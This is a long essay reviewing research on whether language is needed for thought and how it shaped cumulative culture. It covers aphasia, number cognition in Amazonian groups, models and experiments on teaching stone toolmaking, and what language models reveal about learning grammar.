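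Activity in a brain area during a task doesn't show that the area is necessary for the task. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova and colleagues found that pictures of events activate the language network, though less than sentences about the same events. Yet people with aphasia could judge the pictures as well as healthy people. Healthy adults may put what they see into words out of habit, without needing the words to understand it.

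Fedorenko and colleagues add that language doesn't guarantee good reasoning. They cite people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* disputes the Williams syndrome example, citing growing evidence that language is impaired in people with the syndrome, particularly early on. Even if both examples hold, they count only against the view that language is sufficient for thought. Language could still be necessary for thought, along with other things.

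### Adults in a room with one blue wall

Spelke and Carruthers's idea that language links separate mental systems led to a well-known series of experiments. An adult hides a toy in one corner of a small rectangular room, then disorients the child by turning them around. In a bare room, the correct corner looks the same as the one diagonally opposite. In the 1990s, Linda Hermer and Spelke found that young children searched both corners equally often even when one wall was blue, whereas adults used the blue wall to tell the corners apart.

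In 1999, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Alla Katsnelson asked adults to repeat a recorded passage aloud while they did the task. These adults ignored the wall's colour, as the children had, but adults who clapped along to a rhythm still used it. This suggested that people need language to combine the room's shape with the colour of its walls.

In 2008, Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe obtained the result only when they didn't tell the adults what the task would be. It disappeared in a larger room, and a spatial second task interfered at least as much as a verbal one. Fedorenko and colleagues also cite a study of reorientation in people with severe aphasia as evidence against a special role for language in combining information. The original experiment is therefore poor support for the idea that people need language to link separate systems.

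Other experiments that use a verbal task to block inner speech have similar problems. Kean and colleagues point out that these experiments need to include an equally difficult non-verbal distraction, and many don't. Repeating syllables also occupies brain areas for hearing and producing speech, which are separate from those for grammar and word meaning.

### Counting without number words

The Pirahã provide better evidence that words matter. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) tested seven Pirahã adults, although most of the data came from four men. When Gordon laid out batteries or nuts and asked them to put down the same number of batteries, they did well with two or three objects but much worse with more. The standard deviation of their answers was about 15% of the number of objects, which means that someone estimating eight objects would be exactly right only about a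 third of the time. Gordon concluded that the lack of number words left the Pirahã unable to represent exact quantities above three.

In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues repeated Gordon's work with 14 adults, using spools of thread and balloons. They found that Pirahã has no word for exactly one. When they removed spools one at a time from a set of ten, some speakers were already using *hói*, the supposed word for "one", when six were left. But the participants did much better than Gordon's on the simplest task.

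| How the experimenter showed the spools | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| In an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a line that was then hidden | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled around on an uneven surface. Their own participants clearly understood that seven balloons don't match eight spools, so they had the idea of an exact quantity without words for it. They lacked a way to keep track of that quantity once they could no longer pair the objects directly. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reports that Spelke and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene doubted these results, and Spelke raised the possibility of experimental bias.

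The Mundurukú, a second Amazonian group, show a similar pattern. They have no words for numbers above five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group*, found that the Mundurukú could compare and add large quantities approximately but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

The Pirahã and the Mundurukú may have little reason to count, so deaf homesigners in Nicaragua, who live among people who count and use money, are a useful comparison. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four such adults, who had jobs and earned money. When the homesigners held up fingers to show how many objects they had seen, the number was often only approximately right for sets of more than three. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) cites this as evidence that living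 in a numerate culture isn't enough. But the homesigners had also missed most ordinary schooling, so the study can't separate the effect of number words from the effect of the counting practice that children learn along with them.

Number words also help people who already know them. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, report that English speakers who are unable to count perform much like the Pirahã. The aphasia patient S.A. could still read and write digits, which may explain why he calculated well despite a poor command of number words. People apparently need symbols to keep track of large exact numbers, though the symbols don't have to be words.

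Exact number is therefore the clearest case in which language enables thinking that would otherwise be very hard. But exact number depends on words or other learned symbols, not on syntax in general. Pirahã is a full human language, yet its speakers have trouble remembering exact quantities, such as six spools.

### Learning what other people believe

In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported on a study of how well users of Nicaraguan Sign Language understood false beliefs. They used a picture task that required very little language. Adults from the first cohort, who had grown up with an early form of the language, used few signs for mental states and generally failed the task. Younger signers, who had learned a richer form, did better. Over the two years after the first test, some of the adults learned more signs for mental states and began to pass.

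The first cohort had decades of experience with other people, so social experience alone was apparently not enough. Because the same adults later improved, a permanent difference between the two cohorts is an unlikely explanation. But the groups were small, and a person can fail a picture task and still understand that people can be mistaken. These adults had probably deceived someone or noticed that someone was wrong at some point in their lives.

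Together with the evidence from aphasia, the study suggests that people need language to develop a mature understanding of beliefs but can keep that understanding after losing their grammar. Lupyan and colleagues propose that people mostly find out what others think by being told, so someone who rarely hears about beliefs has little to learn from. If so, language supplies information about other minds, and thoughts about them need not consist of sentences.

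Lupyan and colleagues also make the broader objection that language and reasoning may occupy separate brain areas in adults because practice has made language processing specialised. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the areas are already separate in young children, but the youngest children with clear results are about four and have been learning language for years.

There is some direct evidence that words help children and other animals learn to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues mention studies in which children or apes who learned a symbol for "same" became able to solve problems about relations between objects. They also note that deaf people who grew up with little or no language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some of these abilities develop late. So not all complex thought requires language, but language may still make many kinds of thought much easier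 to acquire.

### Could thought have evolved first?

Researchers cannot give these tests to people who lived 300,000 years ago, so they look to babies and other animals for evidence about evolution. Apes, crows and octopuses solve difficult problems, apparently without anything like language. It is less clear that they reason logically. Suppose food is under one of two cups and an ape sees that the left cup is empty. The ape may think "left or right, and not left, so right", or it may just search the remaining cup. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, is sceptical that animals and babies have mental symbols for words like *or*. If they lack such symbols, language could have contributed more to logic than the evidence from adults suggests.

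Fedorenko and colleagues think it more plausible that language and reasoning evolved together, since several brain networks expanded in our lineage and each could have helped people survive. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the growth of one network drove the growth of the others. Their evidence from living adults can't settle this, because an ability that once depended on language might no longer do so. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, more of what individuals had first needed to learn gradually became innate through selection. The same could have happened to kinds of reasoning that our ancestors first learned by talking.

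Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages are well suited to communication. For example, languages tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Chomsky regards ambiguity as evidence that language is for thought, because ambiguity hinders communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words when the context makes the meaning clear, and that thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous. Someone who thinks *Emma saw the pirate with binoculars* normally knows who has the binoculars. These are good reasons to believe that communication shaped today's languages. They are weaker evidence of what the capacity for language was first used for, because generations of speakers could have reshaped languages for conversation long after that capacity evolved.

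The evidence from aphasia matters more for the theory that Merge first helped people to think. Varley and colleagues consider two explanations for their results. Sentences and arithmetic might share one system for building structure, and aphasia might cut off only sentences from it. Or adults might have a separate system for each.

A shared system would help Berwick and Chomsky's theory, because Merge could then survive in people who can no longer speak or understand sentences. But the system would have to lie outside the areas that process syntax in healthy people, since those areas show little activity during arithmetic. Defenders of the theory would need to say where the system is and how to detect it.

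If sentences and planning depend on separate systems, and already did when Merge appeared, a mutation that improved only the system for sentences would not have made its first carrier a better planner. Merge would then have lacked the advantage it needed to spread before anyone else had it.

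## Language, teaching and the accumulation of culture

Even if language did little to help individuals think, it could have changed what they learned from each other. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, because each generation keeps most of what the previous one knew and improves on it. He attributes this to accurate copying through imitation, teaching and language. The result is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques beyond what one individual could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives more weight to group size, because people with more neighbours have more ideas to copy and combine. The biologist Kevin Laland thinks language began as a way of teaching.

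The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry counted language among the major transitions in evolution, along with the origin of the genetic code and of many-celled organisms, because it is a new system of inheritance. Like DNA, language combines a limited set of units into an unlimited number of messages. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, describe how inheriting culture differs from inheriting genes. Parents pass on genes only to their children, usually two or three decades after their own birth, whereas people can pass on information seconds after learning it, and learners can choose whom to copy. People can also learn by watching what is happening now, but language lets them learn about past events, such as last year's flood.

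A major transition in biology often also involves individuals merging into a larger unit, as single cells did in animals. Humans fit this description badly because they move between groups and have their own children. Szathmáry accepts that human groups are too short-lived for a purely biological transition of this kind, whereas Waring and Wood believe that one is under way through culture. The claim about inheritance doesn't depend on which of these views is right.

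According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans differ from other apes mainly in their skill at learning from others, and much of their other intelligence develops from that. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and others gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but much better on tests of social learning and communication. However, most children of that age can already talk, so the comparison can't show whether social skills made language possible or language improved the social skills.

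### A steep curve and a true threshold

Transmission fidelity is the probability, p, that a learner copies a skill correctly. Suppose that each person who has a skill teaches one other person, and that the chain ends at the first failure. The average number of people in the chain, including the first, is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

This gives 10 people when p is 0.90, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. A 10% improvement in copying, from 0.90 to 0.99, makes the chain ten times as long. But the curve only gets steeper, without a tipping point, and every chain eventually ends unless copying is perfect.

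A true threshold appears when people teach more than one pupil. If each holder of a skill teaches n people, and each pupil learns it with probability p, each holder produces np new holders on average. Suppose 100 people know how to make a fish trap and each teaches two others. If p is 0.4, each generation has 0.8 times as many trap makers as the last, and about 11 remain after ten generations. If p is 0.6, the multiplier is 1.2 and there are about 620. The skill can persist only if np is above 1, just as a chain reaction in uranium grows only if the neutrons from each fission cause more than one further fission on average.

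Even then, a skill can disappear through bad luck. If each person teaches two pupils and p is 0.6, a skill that only one person knows has a 44% chance of dying out. If ten people know it, the chance is about 3 in 10,000.

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, reach the same condition from the learner's side. In their model, n is the number of adults each young person tries to learn from. In a population of constant size, this equals the average number of pupils per adult. The share of people with the skill, x, settles where

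x = 1 − (1 − px)^n

With one adult to learn from, the skill always declines, because some learners fail and have no one else to teach them. With two, the share of people who have the skill holds steady at x = (2p − 1)/p² whenever p, the chance of learning it from a skilled adult, is above 0.5.

| Chance of a correct copy (p) | Average length of a single chain | Share with the skill if each learner has two adults to learn from |
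| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 1.8 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.99% |

The two effects occur at different values of p. Raising p from 0.45 to 0.55 keeps the skill from dying out but barely lengthens a single chain, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the chain ten times as long but hardly changes how many people have the skill. So a large effect of fidelity is not in itself evidence of a threshold.

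Contact with more adults can also take a skill over the threshold. Enquist and colleagues calculate that with ten adults to learn from, a transmission probability (p) of 0.23 is enough for 90% of people to have the skill. Language could therefore have helped by making each lesson more accurate, but living in a larger camp could also have helped by giving learners more people to learn from.

Accuracy matters more for complicated skills. If a tool requires fifty actions, like the Neanderthal tools that Dediu and Levinson describe, a learner who copies each action correctly 95% of the time has an 8% chance of getting all fifty right. With 99% accuracy, the chance is 61%. If each toolmaker has two pupils, the average number who learn the skill, np, rises from 0.15 to 1.2, which is enough for the skill to persist. The calculation is too strict, because it assumes that one mistake ruins everything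 and that learners can't correct mistakes through practice. But it shows how language might have made complex technology possible while making little difference to simple skills.

### When culture starts to accumulate

A skill can persist without improving. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated groups that begin with two simple cultural traits out of a possible ten. At each step, the group invents another simple trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. More useful traits are less likely to disappear. Each simulation runs for 5,000 steps.

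Culture accumulated only when the probability of a loss was 0.5 or lower, and accumulation increased sharply when that probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how many traits a group had and how complex and useful they were. The rate of combination explained 30%, while the rate of new invention had no clear effect.

The threshold of 0.5 follows from the model's design, because the four probabilities add up to 1 and losses therefore equal gains at 0.5. When the probability of loss is 0.4, a group gains six traits for every four it loses and should have about 1,000 by the end. At 0.6, it keeps running out of traits. Loss still mattered most when Lewis and Laland let the rates vary independently, which is better support for their conclusion.

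The 0.5 also doesn't measure copying accuracy directly, because Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity, since traits last longer when people copy them better. They say that nobody has measured the fidelity of different ways of learning. Their model supports the idea that a modest improvement in copying could start culture accumulating, but it can't show whether language provided this improvement or how large it was.

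A related model, presented in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, may help explain why so few species have crossed the threshold. In the model, populations of mostly solitary learners have to pass through a stage in which relying on others doesn't yet benefit them, because better copying is of little use until others know something worth copying. The more social learning there already is, the easier this stage becomes.

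### Lessons in making stone tools

To test whether speech improves copying, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) taught 184 students to strike sharp flakes from flint with a hammerstone (*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*). Human ancestors were making such tools, known as Oldowan, by 2.5 million years ago.

Each student had a five-minute lesson, took a test and then taught the next student. An expert taught the first student in each chain. There were six chains for each of five kinds of lesson, with up to five or ten people in a chain. The researchers paid students more if they did well and, when teaching was allowed, if their pupils did well too. The researchers measured performance in six ways, and the table shows estimates for the first student in a chain on three of these measures.

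| What happened in the lesson | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pupil saw only finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| The pupil watched the tutor | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| The tutor could also slow down and adjust the pupil's grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| The tutor and pupil could also gesture | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
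| They could also speak | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

Pupils who watched the tutor did not do clearly better than those who saw only the flakes. Simple teaching improved results on some measures, and pupils who could speak did best overall. Speech made almost no difference to the share of usable flakes, which had already risen when the tutor could adjust the pupil's grip.

The advantage had faded by the fifth student, when performance was similar whatever the kind of lesson. Spoken advice about where to strike survived for a while, but knowledge of the right angle soon vanished. Enquist and colleagues' model predicts this loss when each learner has only one teacher. The experiment is therefore evidence about how faithfully a short lesson passes on a skill, but not about whether the skill would survive in a group where learners could ask several people.

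Morgan and colleagues propose that dependence on stone tools favoured better teaching and eventually language. Poor copying might explain why Oldowan tools changed so little for 700,000 years. They infer that the makers of the more complex Acheulean tools had at least simple teaching and possibly a protolanguage.

However, Morgan and colleagues' participants had five minutes to learn, while real toolmakers had years, so the study can't rule out that the differences would disappear with enough practice. The first tools may not have needed teaching. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, gave people stones and a puzzle without any instruction. Twenty-five participants who didn't know the early techniques worked them out alone. Although these participants had modern brains and had grown up among tools, the result weakens the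 inference from Oldowan tools to teaching, and weakens the inference to language even more.

### Does speech add anything to gesture?

Two earlier studies found little benefit from speech. In 1997, Katsuhiko Ohnuma and colleagues taught 20 people to make Levallois flakes, which require careful preparation of the stone. Later, Shelby Putt and colleagues taught 24 people to make handaxes. In both studies, the tools people made after spoken lessons were no better than those made after silent lessons.

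In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) also tested speech without gesture. They divided 71 students into four groups and scored the quality of their flakes. Scores averaged 1.7 with no instruction, 2.1 with speech alone, 3.0 with gesture alone and 3.8 with both. Speech alone was not significantly better than no instruction, and adding speech to gesture brought no significant improvement. But only 11 students received both, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Cataldo and colleagues also point out that in Morgan and colleagues' experiment, speech did not significantly outperform gesture on any single measure. Morgan and colleagues base their claim on all six measures together.

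People who talk about a tool normally also show it, so a tutor who can't point or demonstrate is an unnatural comparison. The tutors in the silent groups also still had language. They had learned the method through it and could decide in words what to convey with their hands. These studies therefore compare ways of expressing language more than they test the effect of having it.

The most helpful result comes from *Teaching to make stone tools* (Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera, 2017), which separated understanding a method from being able to carry it out. Thirty beginners received blocks of the same shape and size. The method was to turn the block over after each flake and strike the scar that flake had left. Everyone first practised beside an expert, then worked alone.

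| Lesson | Flakes made by the method, beside the expert | Flakes made by the method, alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching | 6% | 2% |
| Gesture | 59% | 5% |
| Speech | 80% | 53% |

All three groups made about the same number of flakes, but once the expert had gone, only people who had heard an explanation still used the method much. Speech seems to help people remember a plan more than it improves their manual skill. This could also explain why Putt and colleagues' spoken-lesson group followed the tutor's technique more closely but lacked the skill to make it work.

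### Harder tasks and longer chains

Other experiments suggest that teaching matters mainly when a task is hard. Nakata and Takezawa (2023) describe several in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*. Teaching made no clear difference when people passed on designs for paper planes, but it did help when they used 13 kinds of material to build baskets for carrying rice. People could copy a simple knot from the finished product, but they needed direct teaching to tie a complex one.

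Nakata and Takezawa found a similar pattern in a computer model in which learners divide limited time between following a teacher and exploring alone. More teaching improved results over the generations when learners could not master the task alone in the time available. On easier tasks, teaching used up time that learners could have spent finding something better. This fits the calculation for the fifty-action tool and suggests that teaching becomes more valuable as culture accumulates, so each could have promoted the other.

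These experiments don't quite show cumulative culture. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, point out that a chain of people may only solve a problem faster than an individual, who could have reached the same solution with more time. One person could probably build a very good basket in an afternoon. Nobody could invent a modern ship alone, but it is hard to reproduce the history of shipbuilding in a laboratory.

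### Acting together

Language can also help people coordinate, even if nobody remembers afterwards what they said. Suppose Emma's group wants to trap deer at a river crossing the next morning. Someone has to refer to a place nobody can see and a time that hasn't come, then say who will wait at the river and who will drive the deer. The plan only has to work once, and its success depends on whether everyone understands it now, so the mathematics of long chains doesn't apply.

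Laland (2016), in *The origins of language in teaching*, describes several kinds of cooperation that language makes easier. To trade different goods, people must agree on a rate of exchange, which would be very difficult without at least a protolanguage or shared gestures. Agreements about future exchange also allow a division of labour, because someone can spend all day making spears only if they can rely on others to bring food. Shared explicit rules also allow people to punish a cheat together.

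Reputation may have its own threshold. In a model of cooperation between strangers by Nowak and others, helping can pay only if

q > c/b

where q is the chance of knowing the other person's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the person who receives help. If help costs one meal and saves the receiver four, q has to be above 0.25. People who know only what they have seen for themselves might fall below this level in a large group. Gossip could take them over it, since one witness can tell everyone else. This would be a tipping point in cooperation that doesn't require any improvement in technology.

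Some coordination is possible without language. Wolves and lions hunt together, and people can point to where they want someone to stand. A protolanguage would be enough to propose a plan such as *Deer river tomorrow*. Syntax becomes more valuable when an agreement has conditions, as in *I will give you the spear if you bring the meat that you promised my brother*. There is much less experimental evidence on language's role in coordination than on its role in toolmaking, and Cataldo and colleagues call for tests of how well speech conveys social information.

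### Why believe what people say?

Gossip and agreements are useful only if people can trust them. Many biologists think animal signals stay honest because they are hard to produce, so a weak animal can't easily fake a display that takes great strength. Words take very little effort. If Emma can say there is no food by the river and then eat it all herself, her neighbours would do better to ignore her, and then she has no reason to speak. Another question is why anyone would give away useful information at all.

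Laland's answer is that language began in teaching close relatives. A mother who lies to her child about which berries are poisonous harms her own descendants. Biologists often express the advantage of helping relatives with Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping when

r·b > c

where r measures how closely the two are related. It is 0.5 for a child or full sibling and 0.125 for a first cousin. If a lesson is worth 4 units to the pupil and costs the teacher 1, r has to be above 0.25, so teaching a child pays but teaching a cousin doesn't. If words reduce the cost to 0.4, the limit falls to 0.1 and cousins qualify too. Language could therefore raise both n and p, the two numbers that decide whether a skill persists.

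Laland lists seven conditions that a theory of language's first function should meet. Among other things, it should explain why early language was honest, how a few words could be useful, how words acquired meaning and why only humans have language. The idea that language first served teaching does well on the first three of these. A parent can say "here" while pointing to the right spot on a stone, which makes the word useful and shows what it means. Laland knows of no other published theory that meets all seven conditions.

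Teaching explains less well why only humans have language. Laland says that only our ancestors taught widely enough for language to evolve, but this leaves open why they did. His suggestions, including long childhoods and hard-to-get food, are plausible but difficult to test. The theory also explains first words better than syntax. Commands like "dig here" need hardly any grammar, and teaching that needs grammar is useful only to people who already have a good deal of it.

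Trust could have rested on reputation as well as kinship, since people can check many claims for themselves and stop listening to liars. Cataldo and colleagues note that the Ju/'hoansi, a San people, devote about 80% of their evening conversations to social topics and stories, and that hunter-gatherers seldom talk about technical knowledge. They suggest that gesture may have evolved for teaching toolmaking and speech for social life, though what people talk about today is only weak evidence of why their ancestors began to talk.

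### Culture without language

Animals have traditions without language. Lewis and Laland mention 39 among chimpanzees, including ways of using tools and courting. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned from one trained bee to pull a string. The technique spread to most of the colony's foragers, though almost no bee could discover it alone. Therefore, neither social learning nor the ability to keep a skill going is enough to explain human culture.

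Some animal behaviour improves over generations. When researchers repeatedly replace one member of a pair of homing pigeons with a naive bird, the pair's route gradually becomes more direct. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces this in simulated travellers that lack sophisticated communication or thought. However, a route can't get better than a straight line, and nobody has seen pigeons build one improvement on another to produce something as complex as a fishing net.

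People also pass on much without explaining it. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* reports that children can copy a design without having seen anyone make it. Adults in laboratory chains can improve a wheel without understanding why it goes faster. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, many hunter-gatherers teach by letting children watch them do a task, perhaps more slowly than usual. Words also can't replace practice. Singh and colleagues cite adze makers in the New Guinea village of Langda, who serve apprenticeships of several years even though everyone there has a full language.

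These examples count against the claim that culture can't accumulate at all without language, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that language raised the limit on how complicated an inherited skill could be. A child may learn to weave by watching, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn the rules of inheritance or the date of a distant festival that way.

Population size can limit accumulation too. In 2004, Henrich published a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average skill of the group changes in each generation by

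−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical learner falls short of the best person, β is how much learners vary and N is the number of learners. Skill improves only if N is above a critical size. If α is 8 times β, that size is about 1,670 people. If better teaching reduces α to 6 times β, it is only about 230. Language and population can therefore partly replace each other.

Henrich used this model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. He argued that rising seas had cut their ancestors off from the Australian mainland, leaving too few people to maintain complex skills. Archaeologists dispute this, and Nichols and colleagues attribute part of the problem to unclear definitions of learning in Henrich's earlier work. Evidence from elsewhere gives the general idea more support. Waring and Wood cite research from Oceania in which larger populations had more complex technology.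 *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment on tasks such as tying complex knots, in which groups whose learners could watch five people improved much more than those whose learners could watch only one.

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that culture is more likely to accumulate in groups that are only partly connected. If everyone copies the same early success, nobody keeps working on the alternatives that might later combine with it.

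Language could have existed long before it had its largest effects. Technology could have advanced rapidly once populations grew or met more often, without any change in language or the brain.

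## What large language models show about language and cognition

Everyone who has learned a language has had a human brain, so studies of people can't show how much grammar a more general learner could pick up from examples. Large language models are useful here because nobody writes grammatical rules into them. Engineers first train these neural networks to predict text, then usually train them further on tasks and feedback. The models also raise the question of whether becoming good at language makes a system good at thinking.

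Chomsky has long argued that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language without innate help. His standard example is how English speakers turn *The pirate who will see Emma will hide* into the question *Will the pirate who will see Emma hide?* They move the second *will* because the first is inside the phrase *the pirate who will see Emma*. A child who had heard only short questions like *Will the pirate hide?* could just as well conclude that the first *will* moves, which would give *Will the pirate who see Emma will hide?* Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that fewer than one in 1,000 sentences spoken to children would correct this mistake. Yet children over about four and a half consistently use the right rule.

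The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they learn complex grammar from text without any innate grammatical principles. Futrell and Mahowald, in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), don't think models replace linguistic theory, but they reject the idea that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings. In one experiment they cite, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned to move the first auxiliary verb, while networks trained to predict text from the same data learned the rule that depends on how words group into phrases.

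### Languages no child could learn

In a 2023 New York Times article, Chomsky and two co-authors claimed that large language models can learn "impossible" languages, whose rules are unlike those of any human language, as readily as real ones. If so, the models' success with English wouldn't explain how children learn it or why human languages resemble each other.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered a collection of English texts in different ways and trained new copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on each version. The table shows some of their changes applied to one sentence.

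| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Every other word first, then the rest | Emma the with saw pirate binoculars |
| Full reversal | binoculars with pirate the saw Emma |
| Fixed shuffle | pirate Emma with the binoculars saw (all six-word sentences use this order) |
| Random shuffle | A new order for every sentence |
| Verb ending moved four words to the right | Emma see the pirate with binoculars *-s* |

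They measured learning by perplexity, which is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on ordinary English and the highest on the random shuffle, followed by the fixed shuffles. The differences were small for reversed sentences and displaced verb endings.

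The random shuffle reveals little about the model. Six different words can be ordered in 720 ways, so if only one order makes sense, shuffling them would roughly triple even a perfect learner's perplexity. The fixed shuffles are more informative, because a perfect learner could undo them and do as well as on English. GPT-2 did much worse. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns best when words that help to predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes later work that supports this. So GPT-2 has a bias that suits human language, but it is a bias towards nearby words, not necessarily towards phrases.

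The displaced verb endings were meant as a test of phrases against counting. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that this test compares an ending four words away with one right next to the verb, so distance alone could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would move the ending in both languages:

- By counting: *He clean it with a big -s red broom.*
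- By phrase: *He clean it -s with a big red broom.*

In the second sentence, the ending always follows the object, however long the object is. Linguists expect children to find this kind of rule much easier than counting, and it would be interesting to know whether models do too.

Other researchers have found less difference in how easily models learn real and impossible languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. However, some of the altered languages are weak tests. One only swaps the first and third words of each sentence, and another reverses whole sentences, which keeps every phrase together. When neighbouring words were swapped throughout the sentence, GPT-2 learned the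 real language more easily in eight of nine cases.

The gap also shrinks in larger models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, found that moving verb endings four words later raised GPT-2's perplexity by 33%, but raised that of a model over 100 times larger by only 1%. For a fixed shuffle, the increase fell from 58% to 17%. The larger models had already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text before training on the altered text, and people who already know English can also learn to read it backwards. The result may therefore support Chomsky less than it seems to.

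The claim that models learn all languages equally well is therefore wrong, at least for small models and badly scrambled sentences. But this does not show that models share children's biases. *A promise of LLMs* notes that models seem to have a weaker preference for natural languages than people do, and that children will reshape a language that breaks common patterns. The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) reports Piantadosi's objection that the notion of an impossible language lacked empirical support.

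It is also unclear whether language models are general learners. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, point out that engineers designed them to learn human languages. Engineers tried many designs and kept those that worked well on human text, so the designs may contain useful biases that nobody added deliberately.

### A child's share of words

A five-year-old has heard perhaps 10 to 50 million words, while large models train on trillions. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed models trained on 100 million words or fewer. On a common test of grammar, the best model chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 81% of the time after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. But these models usually went through the same text several times, whereas a child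 hears each remark once.

Yang and colleagues tested rules that are supposed to be especially hard to learn from examples. They removed the sentences they counted as direct evidence for three of these rules, and found no such sentences for the *wanna* rule. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models, and for comparison a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. Guessing would score 50%.

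| Kind of sentence to reject | Transformer, 10 million words | Simple model, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Simple model, 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?* | 68% | 58% | 72% | 61% |
| *Will the pirate who see Emma will hide?* | 56% | 61% | 54% | 57% |
| *The boy said the girl likes himself.* | 53% | 45% | 65% | 43% |
| *Who do you wanna laugh?* | 78% | 77% | 85% | 75% |

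Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformer did better than chance on all four rules after only 10 million words. But the simple model did even better on questions and almost as well on *wanna*. A model that looks back only four words can't be using phrases inside phrases, so those scores don't show that the transformer was using them. The results for *himself* are more impressive, because the transformer improved with more text while the simple model stayed below chance.

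Chomsky's example remains the hardest. Even after 100 million words, with the direct evidence left in, the transformer scored only 52% on questions. GPT-5.4, a much larger model with much more training, scored over 90% on every part of the test. So a network without built-in grammatical rules can learn these distinctions from enough text, but nobody has shown that it can learn them from what a child hears. Bazin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the small models' results neither refute Chomsky's argument nor show that innate grammar is necessary. Children might have something else that the models lack, such as another person's attention or a better general way of learning.

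Even if large language models learned grammar perfectly, this would only show that grammar can be learned once a language exists. Kirby and colleagues' experiments suggest that languages become easier to learn as they are repeatedly learned, and the models benefit from thousands of years of this process. Deaf homesigners, by contrast, produce some hierarchical structure without any language to copy.

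### Good grammar and good thinking

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova et al., 2024) distinguishes formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of words and grammar, such as knowing to use *are* after *the keys on the cabinet*. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which takes reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding. People need it to follow a story about a false belief, for example. Mahowald and colleagues based the distinction on evidence that the human brain handles language and reasoning separately. They thought models had surprisingly good formal competence but unreliable functional competence, which often required special training or outside tools.

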